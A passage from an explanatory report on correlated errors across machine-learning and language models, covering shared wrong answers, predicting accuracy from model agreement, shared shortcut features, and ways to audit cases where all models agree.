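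Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, shifting their answers towards roughly a million. This pattern accounted for only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's error from question to question, and the correlation between models was still 0.60 to 0.69 without it. Shared knowledge from similar training text could explain some of the rest. The reward models described earlier show how much of an error can come from a common pretraining run.

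Reading the questions that every model fails can help distinguish some of the causes of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed the same five questions. One asked about a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a concrete answer instead.

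Only the last two look like a shortcut. Manrique and colleagues found that models tended to miss such options in general. A researcher could test whether the wording is the cause by replacing "both" with an option that names the two authorities in full. If the models then chose that option, the word "both" had caused the errors, rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

Similarities in how models write can help predict, without labels, which pairs share more mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file compressor to compare 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the compressed sizes show how similarly two models write. After correcting for text length and the mix of characters, they found that models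 that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relation was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Five-model panels chosen for writing less alike gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels.

This method can help an engineer choose a panel, but it can't detect a shortcut that all the models share. To correct for wrong answers that many models tend to choose, Tieman and Markou counted a shared mistake as evidence only if the pair made it more often than expected from the other 36 models' answers. The method therefore attributes a mistake that all 38 models make to chance.

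### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Although agreement can hide errors, researchers have used it to predict accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* reported that plotting models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives nearly a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so they could find the line from unlabelled shifted data and use it to predict accuracy.

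1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled held-out data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the held-out data and on the shifted data.
3. Fit a line that predicts agreement on shifted data from agreement on held-out data.
4. Apply the same line to each model's held-out accuracy.

The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(rate on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(rate on held-out data) + b

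Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the rate is either agreement or accuracy. On one set of satellite images, fitting the agreement rates gave a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. For a model with 60% held-out accuracy, these values predict about 55% accuracy on the shifted images. The line Baek and colleagues fitted to the real accuracies gives 53%.

On the eight shifts where agreement followed a clear line, a refined version of the method had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points and usually beat the alternatives. On two others, wildlife photographs and cancer images from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, and the average error was about five points. Baek and colleagues regard the lack of a clear agreement line as a useful warning sign, because an engineer can check for it without labels. The agreement and accuracy lines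 matched only for neural networks, and often differed for other types of model, such as random forests.

### When every model follows the background

A shared shortcut can make the prediction fail without triggering the warning. Suppose three classifiers sort cows from camels by the background alone. Each also reverses its answer on a random share of the photographs, such as those with a blurred horizon, and these shares are 2%, 5% and 10%. If two models reverse their answers independently at rates e and f, they agree whenever neither or both do so:

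agreement = (1 − e)(1 − f) + ef

This doesn't depend on which animals are in the photographs. The three pairs agree on 93.2%, 88.4% and 86.0% of the held-out data and on exactly the same percentages of the shifted data. The fitted line has a = 1 and b = 0, so the method predicts that accuracy won't change.

On the held-out data, the background always matches the animal, and a model with reversal rate e has an accuracy of 1 − e. If the background misleads on a share m of the shifted data, the true accuracy there is

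(1 − m)(1 − e) + m · e

When m = 25%, as on the coastal farm, the predictions are exactly 20 percentage points too high for one model and more than 20 points too high for the other two.

| Reversal rate | Held-out accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | True shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 98% | 98% | 74% |
| **5%** | 95% | 95% | 72.5% |
| **10%** | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The models' agreement falls exactly on a line, so the check that Baek and colleagues recommend does not detect the shortcut. Including one model that relied on the animal would be enough to detect it. If that model reversed 5% of its answers, its agreement with the background model that also reverses 5% would fall from 90.5% on the held-out data to about 70% on the shifted data, far below the line.

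Theory also suggests that the two lines need not coincide. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. Their models predict numbers, so they measured disagreement by the squared difference between two predictions. They proved that whether disagreement on familiar and shifted data follows a line depends on the size of the network and on what the two models share, such as their training examples or their random weights. When it does follow a line, the line for error has the same slope but can have a different intercept. If the intercepts differ, a prediction that assumes they are the same would be wrong.

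Better accuracy on familiar data sometimes even goes with worse accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious feature. They also mislabelled many of the training images. Among networks that fitted all of the wrong labels, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on shifted data. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were clean, and returned more weakly when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues did not measure agreement, so it is unclear whether the problem could have been detected from unlabelled data.

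### Auditing the cases on which all models agree

The simplest outside evidence is labelled data from a new source. A hundred labelled photographs of cows on beaches would show that every model in the panel relies on the background, even if the models all agree. But the new source has to break the correlation between cows and grass. Photographs from another country are of little use if the cows there also stand on grass, and if only 2% of the photographs show cows on sand, a sample of 200 will contain about four such photographs. A fall in accuracy also isn't enough to identify the feature the models rely on, because a new source usually differs from the original in many ways.

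Feature edits can identify a shortcut that all the models share. The engineer applies the background swap and its control edits to photographs on which all the models agree, including those they label correctly. If every model's answer changes to match the new background, the models share the shortcut. This test works with ordinary held-out photographs, even when background and label are completely correlated. Kohli made a simple edit of this kind by reversing the order in which the instructions listed the possible answers. The panel of judges was then equivalent to 2.15 independent votes instead of 2.18, so the order of the answers did not cause the judges' shared errors.

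An edit can test only a feature that someone has thought of, and a negative result rules out only that feature. To find features to test, the engineer can look at the wrong answers that models share, such as the excess of "contradiction" answers in Kohli's panel, or at features known to be easy to learn.

People can find errors without having a particular feature in mind by labelling a random sample of the agreed cases. With Kohli's error rate of 9.1%, a sample of 50 unanimous answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one mistake. If the sample contains no mistakes at all, the engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate among agreed cases is below about

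3 / n

where n is the sample size. For 300 cases this is 1%. Rare errors require far more labels. If one agreed case in a thousand is wrong, even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing the problem. The people also have to know the right answers and, as with disagreements, label the cases without seeing the models' answers.

Ranking the agreed cases can make the search more efficient. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. In the tenth with the lowest scores, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. A classifier trained to recognise false agreements did better on some kinds of data it was trained on, but on new datasets it was often little better than random review and sometimes worse. Ranking by low confidence will also miss shortcuts that make models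 confident. Part of the sample should therefore remain random, and only this part can be used to estimate the error rate.

This audit is still necessary when researchers review disagreements first. Zerhoudi simulated having human researchers review the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement. Of the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict, 54.8% were wrong by more than the allowed ten percentage points, down from 63.7% before the review.

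Pairs of contradictory claims take less work to check, because software can generate many of them and count the contradictions a model accepts without anyone labelling the answers. But the claims in each pair must actually contradict each other. Software might pair "Most birds can fly" with "Some birds cannot fly", but both are true, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake. A few such pairs can push the supposed lower bound above the real rate of false agreement, so someone should check a sample of the pairs. The method also requires a model that judges each claim separately. An image classifier that outputs one label per photograph can never answer both "cow" and "camel", so its lower bound is always zero.
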